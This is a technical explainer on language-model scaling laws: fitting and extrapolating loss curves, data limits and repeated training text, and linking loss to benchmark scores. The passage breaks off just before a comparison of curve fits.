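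Recent models train on far more tokens per parameter. MAI-Base-1, from 2026, has 34.7 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens in its main run, or about 865 per active parameter. By the refit, the best dense model for the same compute would have about 245 billion parameters and train on 4.2 trillion tokens. The open Trinity model, also from 2026, trained on about 1,300 tokens per active parameter. These ratios are only loosely comparable with 20, because both models are mixture-of-experts models, and counting all their parameters gives ratios of only 31 and 43. But the compute needed to process a token depends mainly on the active parameters, and Microsoft AI trained a small model for so long to keep that compute low.

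A developer who plans for heavy use of a model will use more training compute than the Chinchilla law requires for a given loss, so forecasts of actual training runs should treat the compute-optimal budget as a minimum.

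## Fitting a curve that can be extrapolated

The Chinchilla constants changed considerably when Epoch AI refitted them, and they are specific to DeepMind's text and tokenizer. A developer planning a large run therefore usually trains a series of small models on its own data, fits a curve to their losses and extends it. The developer has to choose the model sizes and token counts, tune each run, hold out the largest of these runs, fit a formula to the rest, check its predictions against the held-out runs, and put an interval around the forecast. A mistake at any step can produce a curve that fits the small runs well but mispredicts the loss of the large one.

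### Two forecasts that worked

The best-known success dates from 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

to the final losses of smaller models, none of which had used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from the run, and the final loss came out close to the curve. The company measured loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It wanted such forecasts because nobody can afford to tune a run of that size by trial and error.

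OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method, citing competition and safety. Its graph of the prediction shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and OpenAI calls the prediction highly accurate without giving a figure for the error. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the fit or convert the error into FLOP. OpenAI also published the forecast only after it knew the result.

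Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, has since published a test that others can check. The page for one of its small models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, describes a forecast that the team registered in advance for a run of 10^23 FLOP, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The fit used 300 times less compute than that run, and the forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the final loss. On a curve with the refitted Chinchilla constants, that error would correspond to about 11 per cent in compute. Marin extrapolated much less far than OpenAI, but it released the models, including several large runs repeated with different random seeds.

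### Choosing sizes and token counts

Suppose a team trains models of 50, 100, 200 and 400 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, then trains all four again on 400 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, the eight runs take 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/600 of GPT-3's training compute. Doubling the parameter count at a fixed number of tokens per parameter quadruples the compute, so the largest model uses about three quarters of the compute in each series.

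Training several small models instead of a large one can save money. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* finds that a large model usually improves the fit more than a small one, although several small models can make up for this by averaging out noise. It also finds that including losses from partway through training greatly improves the fit. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling laws built from small models unreliable.

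*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) illustrates the errors to expect from extrapolation. It fits a law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, some trained on many repetitions of the same text, and predicts the losses of models with 60 to 600 million. The typical error is about 5 per cent on the runs used in the fit and 8 per cent on the larger ones. The paper calls this a clean transfer, and it may be accurate enough to judge how much additional text would help. It is poor for estimating a FLOP budget, because under the 2020 compute law an 8 per cent error in loss means a nearly fivefold error in compute.

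A team can check whether the smallest models are distorting the curve by refitting without them and seeing whether the exponents change. It should also count parameters the same way for every model. When Schaeffer and colleagues shifted every Chinchilla model's parameter count by up to 40 million in either direction, the fitted size exponent ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.

### Why one ratio of tokens to parameters is not enough

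Many developers train all their small models at one ratio, often 20 tokens per parameter. If D = kN in every run, the Chinchilla formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

Both terms now depend on N alone. Published values of α and β are close together, and if they are equal the formula reduces to

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The runs then determine only the sum in brackets. Any A and B that give the same sum fit equally well, however many models the team trains.

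If α = β = 0.35 and k = 20, the pair A = 480, B = 2,000 and the pair A = 1,000, B = 516 predict the same loss for every model in the series. Their predictions differ at any other ratio of tokens to parameters. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 200 tokens per parameter, the second pair predicts a loss 0.20 nats higher. The best ratio is 59 tokens per parameter according to the first pair and 0.15 according to the second. If α and β differ slightly, the data can in principle separate the two terms, but only through a slight curvature that ordinary noise would hide.

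*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* tested how much this matters, using models with 5 to 77 million parameters. In one design, every run used one of twelve fixed ratios of tokens to parameters, all between 1 and 5. The other design combined ten model sizes with twelve amounts of text, from about 10 to 276 million tokens, so the ratio ranged from below 1 to about 55. The team fitted four scaling laws on five collections of text and used the fits from each design to predict the same held-out runs.

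| | Twelve fixed ratios | Grid of sizes and token counts |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained, runs in the fit | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Variation explained, held-out runs | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Typical error in loss, held-out runs | 0.237 | 0.156 |

The design whose curve fitted its own runs more closely was less accurate on new runs, so a close fit did not indicate accurate predictions. On Wikipedia text, Chinchilla fits to the two designs also gave different exponents for the growth of the best model size with compute, 0.36 from the fixed ratios and 0.68 from the grid.

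The grid gave the lower error in 97.3 per cent of 1,500 comparisons. These are weaker evidence than 1,500 independent comparisons would be, because they reuse the same trained models and vary only the random start of the fitting program. The grid gave the lower error in 98.7 per cent of the comparisons on held-out runs chosen by amount of text, as in the grid, but in only 72.1 per cent on those chosen by ratio. When the team drew equal-sized samples of both kinds from 984 runs in five public collections, the more grid-like samples gave the lower error in only 47 per cent of the comparisons at the paper's standard setting. The algebra holds at any scale, but how much a full grid improves on a handful of ratios is still unknown for large models.

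A full grid isn't necessary. The paper recommends two ratios far apart, with half the runs at each and the sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Ratios of 20 and 400 pass its quick test. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail it but can still pass a more exact calculation.

### Tuning each run

A badly tuned model has a higher loss than a well-tuned model of the same size trained on the same data. If the small models are the worst tuned, the curve is too steep and the forecast for the large model is too optimistic. The forecast also fails if the team tunes every small run carefully and then has to guess the settings for the large one.

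*Predict before you train* (2026) applies careful tuning to models trained on records of particle collisions rather than language. For each of 136 combinations of compute budget and model size, the team tried several learning rates and random seeds and kept the run with the lowest loss. They fitted a law to these runs and used it to predict the loss of five larger models, trained with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. The mean error was 0.26 per cent and the maximum was 0.66 per cent.

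If the best learning rate a team finds is at the edge of the range it tried, the true best is probably outside that range. Keeping the best of several seeds also gives the small runs a slight advantage over a single large run, so a fair comparison uses the same selection rule for both or averages over seeds.

### Fitting the formula

A formula for loss needs an irreducible term. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted power laws to five small models and used them to predict the results of three larger ones, with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Without an irreducible term, the predicted loss for the largest model was 0.50 nats too low. Adding the term reduced the average prediction error on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 22 per cent to 6 per cent in one version of the model family and to 10 per cent in another.

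More elaborate formulas bring smaller gains. The same paper fitted formulas to 221 of the Chinchilla runs, with up to 4 billion parameters, and used them to predict the larger runs. A power law was off by 1.34 per cent on average, and a surface quadratic in the logarithms was off by 0.79 per cent. The quadratic may be the better choice for models a few times larger, but it is risky for models a thousand times larger because its slope keeps changing at a constant rate.

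The fitting can also fail. Videau and colleagues fit the logarithm of the loss and use an error measure that limits the influence of outliers. Both they and the tokens-per-parameter team search from many starting points. The fit may have failed if a constant never moves from its starting value or ends at the limit of its permitted range, or if different starting points lead to different constants.

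### Adding an interaction between size and data

The Chinchilla formula leaves out the interaction between size and data that Videau and colleagues, at Meta, found in real training runs. In August 2026 they proposed a formula that restores it:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. With k below 1, parameters and text each help more when the other is plentiful. The paper calls this formula the Skaling law and compares it with the Chinchilla form on two sets of runs, its own 134 and an earlier set of 404 called Farseer. The "far" tests use models beyond the fitted range in both size and amount of training text.

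| Average error in loss | Chinchilla form | Skaling |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's runs, inside the fitted range | 0.81% | 0.33% |
| Meta's runs, far | 5.17% | 0.70% |
| Farseer, inside the fitted range | 0.77% | 0.41% |
| Farseer, far | 2.46% | 2.31% |

Skaling clearly fits better within the range of the data, but there is less evidence that it extrapolates better far beyond that range. The striking result on Meta's runs depends on three models of about 10^22 FLOP, roughly ten times the largest run in the rest of the set. On the seven far models in Farseer, the two forms perform almost equally well. On the original Chinchilla runs, the fitted value of k was close to 1 and the extra constant helped little.

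For a small compute budget, the more useful result may be that Skaling still extrapolates well when fitted with less compute. Videau and colleagues refitted both forms using only the smallest models, trained on every amount of text, and models of every size trained on the least text. This took about a tenth of the fitting compute on Farseer and a fifth on Meta's runs. The Chinchilla form's extrapolation error rose to 9.8 per cent on Farseer and 14.6 per cent on Meta's runs, whereas Skaling's was 1.5 and 1.2 per cent. The runs used in the refit all have far too much or far too little text for the size of the model, which is where an additive formula such as Chinchilla's fits worst.

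The new exponent makes the irreducible loss, E, harder to estimate. On Farseer, the estimate fell from 0.45 nats with the Chinchilla form to 0.03 with Skaling. Videau and colleagues don't believe the irreducible loss of text is that close to zero. A lower k and a higher E both flatten the curve, and none of their runs is large enough to distinguish the two effects.

A developer who will train the large model at the same ratio of data to size as the small ones can fit loss to compute alone, which avoids having to separate the effects of size and data. On Farseer, fitting a separate curve for each ratio predicted the loss of the runs that used the most compute with an average error of 0.99 per cent, against 0.60 for Skaling and 2.34 for the Chinchilla form. The separate curves were the most accurate near the compute-optimal ratio, but a developer can't use them to choose the ratio.

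### Holding out the largest runs

Holding out random runs tests whether a formula can interpolate between runs, and nearly any formula can. The Chinchilla form explained more than 99 per cent of the variation inside both of Meta's test grids, but its predictions for runs far outside them were off by several per cent. A useful test is to hold out the largest runs, predict their losses before anyone looks at them, and then compare the predictions with the actual losses. The team can then refit the formula to all the runs.

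The distance of the test matters as much as its result. In the eight-run plan above, holding out the largest model in each series tests the curve at only four times the fitted compute. Two hypothetical curves show how little that settles:

Curve A: L = 1.820 + 0.73 × (C/10^20)^−0.178

Curve B: L = 1.645 + 0.90 × (C/10^20)^−0.154

The exponents follow from the refitted and the printed Chinchilla constants. The other constants keep the curves within 0.01 nats of each other on small runs between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. That limit is half the variation that Kaplan and colleagues estimated between runs with different random starting points, so no one could tell the curves apart using a realistic set of small runs.

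| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, curve A | Loss, curve B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.477 | 3.474 | 0.003 |
| 10^20 | 2.550 | 2.545 | 0.005 |
| 10^22 | 2.142 | 2.088 | 0.054 |
| 10^24 | 1.962 | 1.863 | 0.099 |

At 4 × 10^20 FLOP the gap is 0.018 nats, which is still within the noise. A held-out run at 10^22 FLOP would settle the question. This is why Marin's 300-fold extrapolation test and the 113-fold test in particle physics are more informative than a close match only a few times beyond the fitted range.

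The gap of 0.1 nats at 10^24 FLOP looks harmless until one fixes a target loss and reads off the compute:

| Target loss | FLOP, curve A | FLOP, curve B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.14 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 4.9 × 10^21 | 2 |
| 1.96 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^22 | 12 |
| 1.85 | 6.1 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 4,000 |

The compute budget is uncertain by a factor of two at two orders of magnitude beyond the small runs, and by a factor of twelve at four orders. The 1.85 target is again just above an irreducible loss, in this case curve A's, so the ratio between the two curves' budgets becomes very large. A target of 1.80 would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP on curve B and is impossible to reach on curve A.

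Some wrong curves are easier to detect. A power law with no irreducible loss, drawn through the losses at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, has an exponent of 0.067 and predicts 1.37 nats at 10^24 FLOP, about 0.6 below curve A. It also misses the loss at 10^19 FLOP by 0.06 nats, so a plot of its errors would show an arch instead of random scatter.

### Stating an interval

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods for estimating scaling laws give a single best curve, even though extrapolation is inherently uncertain. The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which refits the curve to many random samples of the runs and records how much the forecast varies. Schaeffer and colleagues used 4,000 samples. The bootstrap captures noise in the runs, but every refit uses the same formula, so the forecast's uncertainty interval will be too narrow if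 the formula is wrong.

A team can allow for that by repeating the forecast with other formulas, with and without the smallest models, and keeping the full range of forecasts from fits that pass the held-out test. If the held-out errors are larger than the interval predicted, the team needs to widen the interval. The widened interval still applies only to extrapolations up to the distance tested.

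The interval then has to be converted to FLOP. For a small error in loss, the fractional error in compute is roughly

error in loss / (γ × (L − E))

where γ is the exponent of the compute curve. On curve A, a 1 per cent error in loss changes the budget by a factor of about 1.5 at 2.14 nats and slightly more than 2 at 1.96. Larger errors are lopsided. If the target is 1.96 nats and the forecast could be off by 0.05 either way, the budget runs from 1.9 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or from about a sixth of the central figure to twelve times it. Reporting "plus or minus 2.5 per cent" in loss would hide most of this.

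### Bends beyond the data

Every interval of this kind assumes that the curve keeps its shape. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, studied curves that don't. On a logarithmic graph, their formula joins several nearly straight segments with smooth bends, or breaks:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × …

y is the error and x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute or data. Each break adds one bracket with three constants, which set where the bend lies (d), how much the slope changes (c) and how sharp the bend is (f). With no breaks, the formula is a power law plus an irreducible term. Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the largest of the runs available for fitting, then choosing the number of breaks whose curve best predicts them.

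On a benchmark of 20 language tasks, this formula extrapolated best on 75 per cent of the tasks, and the next-best formulas on 10 per cent each. The advantage is much smaller for the loss of language models. In the five cases the team tested, adding an irreducible term to a plain power law cut the error by a factor of 10 to 22. Allowing breaks as well cut the remaining error by less than half in four cases and raised it in the fifth. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several inputs at once, including training settings such as the learning rate, and reports more accurate extrapolations than the Chinchilla form.

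No formula can locate a sharp bend from data that stop well short of it. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, and the error suddenly began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. Each point on their curve averaged more than 1,000 runs, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only when the fit included points from 720 examples or more. When they simulated the curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, they still needed points from at least 415 examples, right at the bend.

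A language model's loss usually changes smoothly because it averages over so many kinds of text. The loss curves had no sharp bend over the ranges forecast for GPT-4 and Delphi, which spanned factors of 10,000 and 300, respectively. These are reasons to expect the next stretch of the curve to be smooth too, but the small runs cannot confirm it.

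## Projecting when new training text runs short

The Chinchilla law assumes that a developer can always find more new text. At about 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, so 6ND becomes 0.3D² and the text a budget calls for is

D = √(C / 0.3)

Training with a hundred times the compute therefore requires ten times the text. Developers who train small models for longer need much more text, so the last column uses Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 ratio of 865 tokens per active parameter.

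| Training FLOP | Parameters at 20 tokens each | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 865 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion | 120 trillion |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 380 trillion |
| 10^29 | 29 trillion | 580 trillion | 3,800 trillion |

### How much text there is

Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether AI training can keep growing until 2030 estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed. (The study's summary says 500 trillion words, which would be about a third more tokens.) Epoch AI expected this stock to grow by half by 2030. At 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds up to 8 × 10^28. The 10^29 run in the table would need slightly more text than the indexed web contains.

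The stock could be as small as 100 trillion tokens, counting only existing collections such as Common Crawl, or as large as 3,000 trillion with private text included. Compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so this 30-fold range becomes a 900-fold range in FLOP, from 3 × 10^27 to 2.7 × 10^30. Quality filtering for FineWeb, a public web dataset, removed about 85 per cent of the tokens. The same cut would leave 75 trillion of the 500 trillion, enough for 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

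The first version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projected that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The revised version projects that training sets will match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train small models for longer than is compute-optimal.

Many of them now do, and at MAI-Base-1's ratio the web's 500 trillion tokens would be enough only for training runs of up to 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Research since 2024 has also changed estimates of how useful repeated text is. Epoch AI's most generous case assumes that models train on their text ten times and that every pass is as useful as new text, which later measurements suggest is too optimistic.

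### What another pass is worth

The 2020 scaling laws allotted too little training text to large models. A developer who knows the right balance between model size and training text, but doesn't have enough new text, can train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this helps by training more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters.

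Their law assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If a pass loses a share δ of its value each time, U unique tokens read once and then R more times are worth

U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

new tokens. When δ is small, this sum is close to

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where R* = (1 − δ)/δ. The best fit gave R* = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6 per cent less than the previous one.

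| Passes in total | Worth, in passes over new text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

Training on the same text four times is thus nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. In the most direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens. The benefit of further passes falls sharply after about 16.

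The law discounts parameters in the same way. A model larger than the best size for a single pass gets less from each extra parameter, with a constant of 5.3 instead of 15.4. Muennighoff and colleagues then put the discounted quantities, N′ and D′, into the Chinchilla formula:

L = 1.87 + 521/N′^0.35 + 1,488/D′^0.35

The best model size for one pass over the data is 0.051 parameters per unique token, or about one parameter for every 20 tokens. The law explained 78 per cent of the variation in loss across 182 runs, compared with 14 per cent for a formula that counts repeated tokens as new.

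### Ten times the compute on the same text

Suppose a developer has 100 billion unique tokens, perhaps because the model is for a language with little text online. The best single-pass model has 5.1 billion parameters, takes 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP to train and has a predicted loss of 2.289 nats.

With ten times the compute and plenty of new text, the developer would make both the model and the dataset 3.2 times as large and reach 2.150. With no new text, the best split under the repetition law is a model of 13.8 billion parameters that reads the text 3.7 times, and the predicted loss is 2.158. The shortage costs only 0.008 nats. Larger budgets suffer more:

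| Rise in compute | Loss if all tokens were new | Loss with the correction | Passes | Rise that would do the same with new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.150 | 2.158 | 3.7 | 8.5 times |
| 100 times | 2.057 | 2.087 | 14 | 43 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.995 | 2.060 | about 50 | 90 times |

No amount of compute would bring the loss below 2.058. A forecaster who ignores repetition makes a small error at first, but eventually projects losses below this limit.

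### When repetition makes a model worse

Under this law, extra passes over the data can stop lowering the loss but can never raise it, so the law doesn't account for overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting in their own runs, removed some of the affected runs before fitting the law, and acknowledged that it greatly underestimates the loss of failing runs, such as those with 44 passes.

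Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token as new in the Chinchilla formula and then add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, with R passes after the first, the penalty is

P × R × N/U

so it grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks with the amount of unique text. They tested the laws by training the model that each one recommended. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the results were:

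| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the losses in the last two rows differ by 0.09 nats. At half the compute, the models chosen using the first two laws had perplexities of 18.95 and 18.65. A developer who followed either law would have got a worse model after doubling the compute budget.

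The two repetition laws lead to opposite recommendations for using extra compute. Muennighoff and colleagues put most of it into more passes over the data, and in a run of 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP their smaller model beat one sized by the Chinchilla law. Lovelace and colleagues put most of it into parameters, but tested this with several hundred times less compute. The recommendation in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) falls between the two, with model size and passes growing at about the same rate until the loss stops falling.

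Chai and Xiong estimate the value of a repeated token by comparing each repeated run with measured losses from single passes over new text, without fitting a law. A token's second reading was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new token. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a new token after four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. A law that counts repeated tokens as a fraction of new ones cannot represent this result.

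They put the cost of repetition, compared with the same amount of new text, at

0.0203 × (R × N/U)^1.07 bits per byte

At roughly 4.5 bytes per token, this adds about 0.02 nats to the tenfold run in the example, for a loss of 2.17. For the hundredfold run, with 36 billion parameters and 14 passes, the penalty is 0.33 nats and the loss is 2.39, worse than the 2.289 of the original single pass. Because the formula comes from models with at most 361 million parameters and one training recipe, the 2.39 is more a sign that this much repetition may be harmful than a forecast of the loss.

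Nobody knows exactly where extra compute stops helping. One way to compare the estimates is to divide the compute at the lowest loss by the compute of the best single pass at 20 tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong's fit gives a ratio of about 35 for 500 million unique tokens. For 100 million, the law of Lovelace and colleagues gives a few hundred. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, repeated that recipe in their own set-up and got about 3,000, while Muennighoff and colleagues had found the lowest loss at a ratio of around 7,000. Differences in training recipe probably explain much of the variation.

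The disagreement matters for training on the whole web. Four passes over 500 trillion tokens would raise the ceiling on compute sixteenfold, to 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP. With the constants of Muennighoff and colleagues, though, a single pass would already bring a model within about 0.02 nats of the irreducible loss. Chai and Xiong's penalty for the four-pass run is about 0.04 nats, so by these estimates the extra passes would raise the loss. Yet Baron and colleagues show that under the law of Lovelace and colleagues, loss falls steadily as compute grows when the stock of text is large. All of these experiments used a tiny fraction of the web, so they can't settle the disagreement.

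### Separate terms for unique and total tokens

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, published in May, give unique tokens and total tokens a term each. With U for unique tokens and D for all tokens processed, their law is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

The three parts of h account for too small a model, too little training, and overfitting. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. When h is small, the loss is close to E plus a multiple of h, as in the Chinchilla law. When h is large, the loss levels off at L₀ instead of rising without limit.

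More passes shrink only the second term. With unlimited training on fixed text, the best model size is the one that balances the other two:

N^(α+γ) = (αa/γc) × U^δ

Making the model larger than this raises the loss, however long the developer trains it. With the paper's illustrative exponents (α = 0.34, γ = 0.5, δ = 1), ten times as much unique text would support a model about 15 times as large.

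Extra passes over the data never raise the loss this law predicts, because Bryant and Liu define the loss as the lowest value reached at any point in training. Lovelace and colleagues use the loss at the end of training. A forecaster who takes constants from Bryant and Liu therefore assumes that the developer saves the model before it starts to overfit.

They ran four experiments, on handwritten digits, small photographs, simulated fluid flow and simple children's stories. Together these took 6 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1/50,000 of GPT-3's compute. They also refitted the law to five published sets of language-model runs. In each case they held out roughly the tenth of the runs with the most compute, or with the largest amount of unique data, and predicted the losses of those runs. Their law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests.

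Only one of the published sets, from Muennighoff and colleagues, includes repeated text:

| Law | Typical error, highest compute | Typical error, most unique text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| Bryant and Liu | 6.0% | 4.6% |

The new law does better than the earlier law on the earlier law's own data, which is good evidence for the separate terms. The other four sets provide little evidence about repetition, since U and D are equal in a single pass. In that case the third term acts as an interaction between model size and data, which may be why the law does well on those sets. Videau and colleagues also found such an interaction useful.

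Bryant and Liu's only language experiment with repeated text used children's stories. In predicting the runs that used the most compute, their law was off by 18 per cent and the 2023 law by 8 per cent. Forecasting would involve a task close to this one, so the new law isn't yet a safe replacement. Even its 6 per cent error on the published runs would make a FLOP budget very uncertain.

Bryant and Liu also account for the price of text. In an example with assumed constants, a developer buying cheap web text would train on it 2.7 times, while one buying licensed text at a hundred times the price would buy much less and train on it 80 times.

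### Heavier regularisation

Part of the penalty for repetition comes from training settings that suit a single pass. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its text. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay to ten times the standard strength, the overfitting coefficient P fell by about 70 per cent. *Pre-training under infinite compute (2025)* had also found that regularisation corrects the overfitting caused by too many passes.

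Baron and colleagues tuned weight decay across 110 combinations of text, model size and number of passes over the text. The best weight decay rises with the number of passes to the power 0.66, so ten times as many passes need 4.6 times the weight decay. They also used ensembling, which means training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. On 100 million tokens, the older recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, at 10^19 FLOP, and more compute then raised it. The new recipe reached 3.27 nats with 10^19 FLOP and less than 3.20 with ten times as much.

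A fitted law handles both stronger weight decay and ensembling well. Stronger weight decay changes the size of the penalty for repeating data, so constants measured with weak regularisation will overstate that penalty. For ensembling, Baron and colleagues added a term for the number of models. Ensembling multiplies the compute needed to run the model, and it may only become worthwhile at more training compute than the largest runs will use. By Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, a second model becomes worthwhile at about 2 × 10^19 FLOP for 100 million tokens. Extrapolated to 500 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 10^32 FLOP.

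Changing the type of model could also help. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings (2025)* uses the 2023 repetition law to compare ordinary language models with diffusion models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right. A model that benefits more from repeated text has a larger R*.

### Better filtering and other kinds of data

Filtering text for quality shrinks the supply further, but it can still improve a model. Under the 2023 law, a developer who keeps the best quarter of a collection and trains on it four times gets the equivalent of 93 per cent as many new tokens as the full collection holds. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the quarter of their text that another model predicted best, and performance on language tasks improved. Removing near-duplicates did not help. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and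 colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about the later fine-tuning of models, concludes that the best selection depends on the task and the budget.

A fitted law can account for the smaller stock of filtered text, but it can account for the improved quality only after someone trains models on that text and fits new constants. Because losses on different kinds of text are hard to compare, Muennighoff and colleagues used task scores to judge computer code as another substitute for new text. Models did as well on language tasks with Python code making up half of their training data as with no code, but did worse when the share was higher.

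Epoch AI assumes that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and it counts each image or second of video as 22 tokens. That comes to 440 trillion tokens, slightly less than the 500 trillion tokens of text. Epoch AI says that adding this data would allow training runs ten times larger, but by the square rule, going from 500 trillion to 940 trillion tokens allows only 3.5 times the compute. A tenfold rise would need about three times the data.

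The assumed figure of 22 tokens per image describes how compactly software might store an image, not how much a model learns about text from it. Epoch AI found too little research to say whether learning from images carries over to text. Adding image tokens to D in a scaling law for text therefore has no experimental basis yet.

### Synthetic text

Developers can also have a model write new training text. This works best where a program can check the answers, as with computer code and mathematics, because developers can then generate many answers and keep the correct ones.

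Epoch AI estimates how much compute it would take to generate synthetic training text for a new model with ten times the training compute of the model generating the text. The generating model has about a third as many parameters, so it normally uses about 2N/3.2 FLOP to produce a token, where N is the new model's parameter count. Epoch AI assumes that reasoning step by step makes the generating model's output as good as that of a model with ten times its training compute, but uses ten times the usual compute per token. Each token then takes about 6.3N FLOP to generate and 6N to train on, so using synthetic text roughly doubles the total compute.

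This adjustment only requires replacing 6ND with 12ND in a projection. It assumes that a synthetic token is as useful for training as a human-written one, and Epoch AI calls the calculation very speculative. Models trained too heavily on model-written text may stagnate or get worse, and imperfect checking lets errors through. Epoch AI left synthetic text out of its totals for these reasons.

The evidence from 2025 is encouraging but limited. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that training on text generated by the model itself can improve on even the best regularised training when done correctly. A scaling law could count such text at less than full value, as with repeated tokens, but researchers would have to estimate that value from experiments comparing synthetic text with new human text at the same compute. The value would probably also depend on which model wrote the text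 and how the developer checked it.

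## Saying what a projected loss means: from loss to benchmark scores

A developer can use a FLOP budget for a target loss to estimate what a run would cost, but not what the model could do afterwards. Under the 2020 joint law, lowering the loss from 1.80 to 1.60 nats takes about 15 times the compute and raises the typical probability the model assigns to the actual next token from 17 to 20 per cent. Those percentages don't show whether the new model will translate a contract correctly or find the error in a program. The loss is also an average over billions of tokens, so the few that determine whether a sum comes out right hardly affect it.

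To link loss to ability in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden used the GPT-3 paper's scores for all eight models on more than twenty benchmarks.

### Fitting scores to loss

He sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, including translation, question answering, arithmetic and unscrambling words. He used the few-shot scores, for which the prompt contains some solved examples.

Raw accuracies aren't comparable across categories, because guessing scores 50 per cent on a yes-or-no test and nothing on a translation. Finnveden therefore normalised each score:

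normalised score = (accuracy − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Where human scores were available, he set the maximum about 5 points above them. For example, on a four-choice test where people score 90 per cent, random guessing scores 25 per cent and the maximum is 95, so an accuracy of 60 per cent becomes a normalised score of 50. He found no good human figure for translation, so he guessed the maximum.

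He then averaged over categories. Averaging over individual benchmarks would have given arithmetic too much weight, because it had ten benchmarks, compared with about four and a half in the average category, and its scores rose sharply with the largest model. He admits that his method gives SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight language tests, no more weight than a single set of analogy questions.

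Finnveden plotted the normalised scores against the logarithm of the loss. Because the 2020 laws are power laws, a straight line on this graph would also be straight if plotted against the logarithm of compute. Scores in most categories rose in nearly straight lines at similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, scrambled words and ANLI, a reasoning test whose questions people wrote to fool language models. On arithmetic and scrambled words, small models made no progress and larger ones improved very fast. On ANLI, only the largest model had begun to improve.

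He fitted both straight lines and S-curves. He left the three exceptions out of the straight-line fits and ANLI out of the S-curve fits. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90 per cent, and thought the S-curves were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

The choice of curve matters a great deal. Suppose a category scores 30 per cent at a loss of 2.20 nats and 55 per cent at 1.80. Both curves pass through these two points, and the joint law converts the losses they predict into compute:

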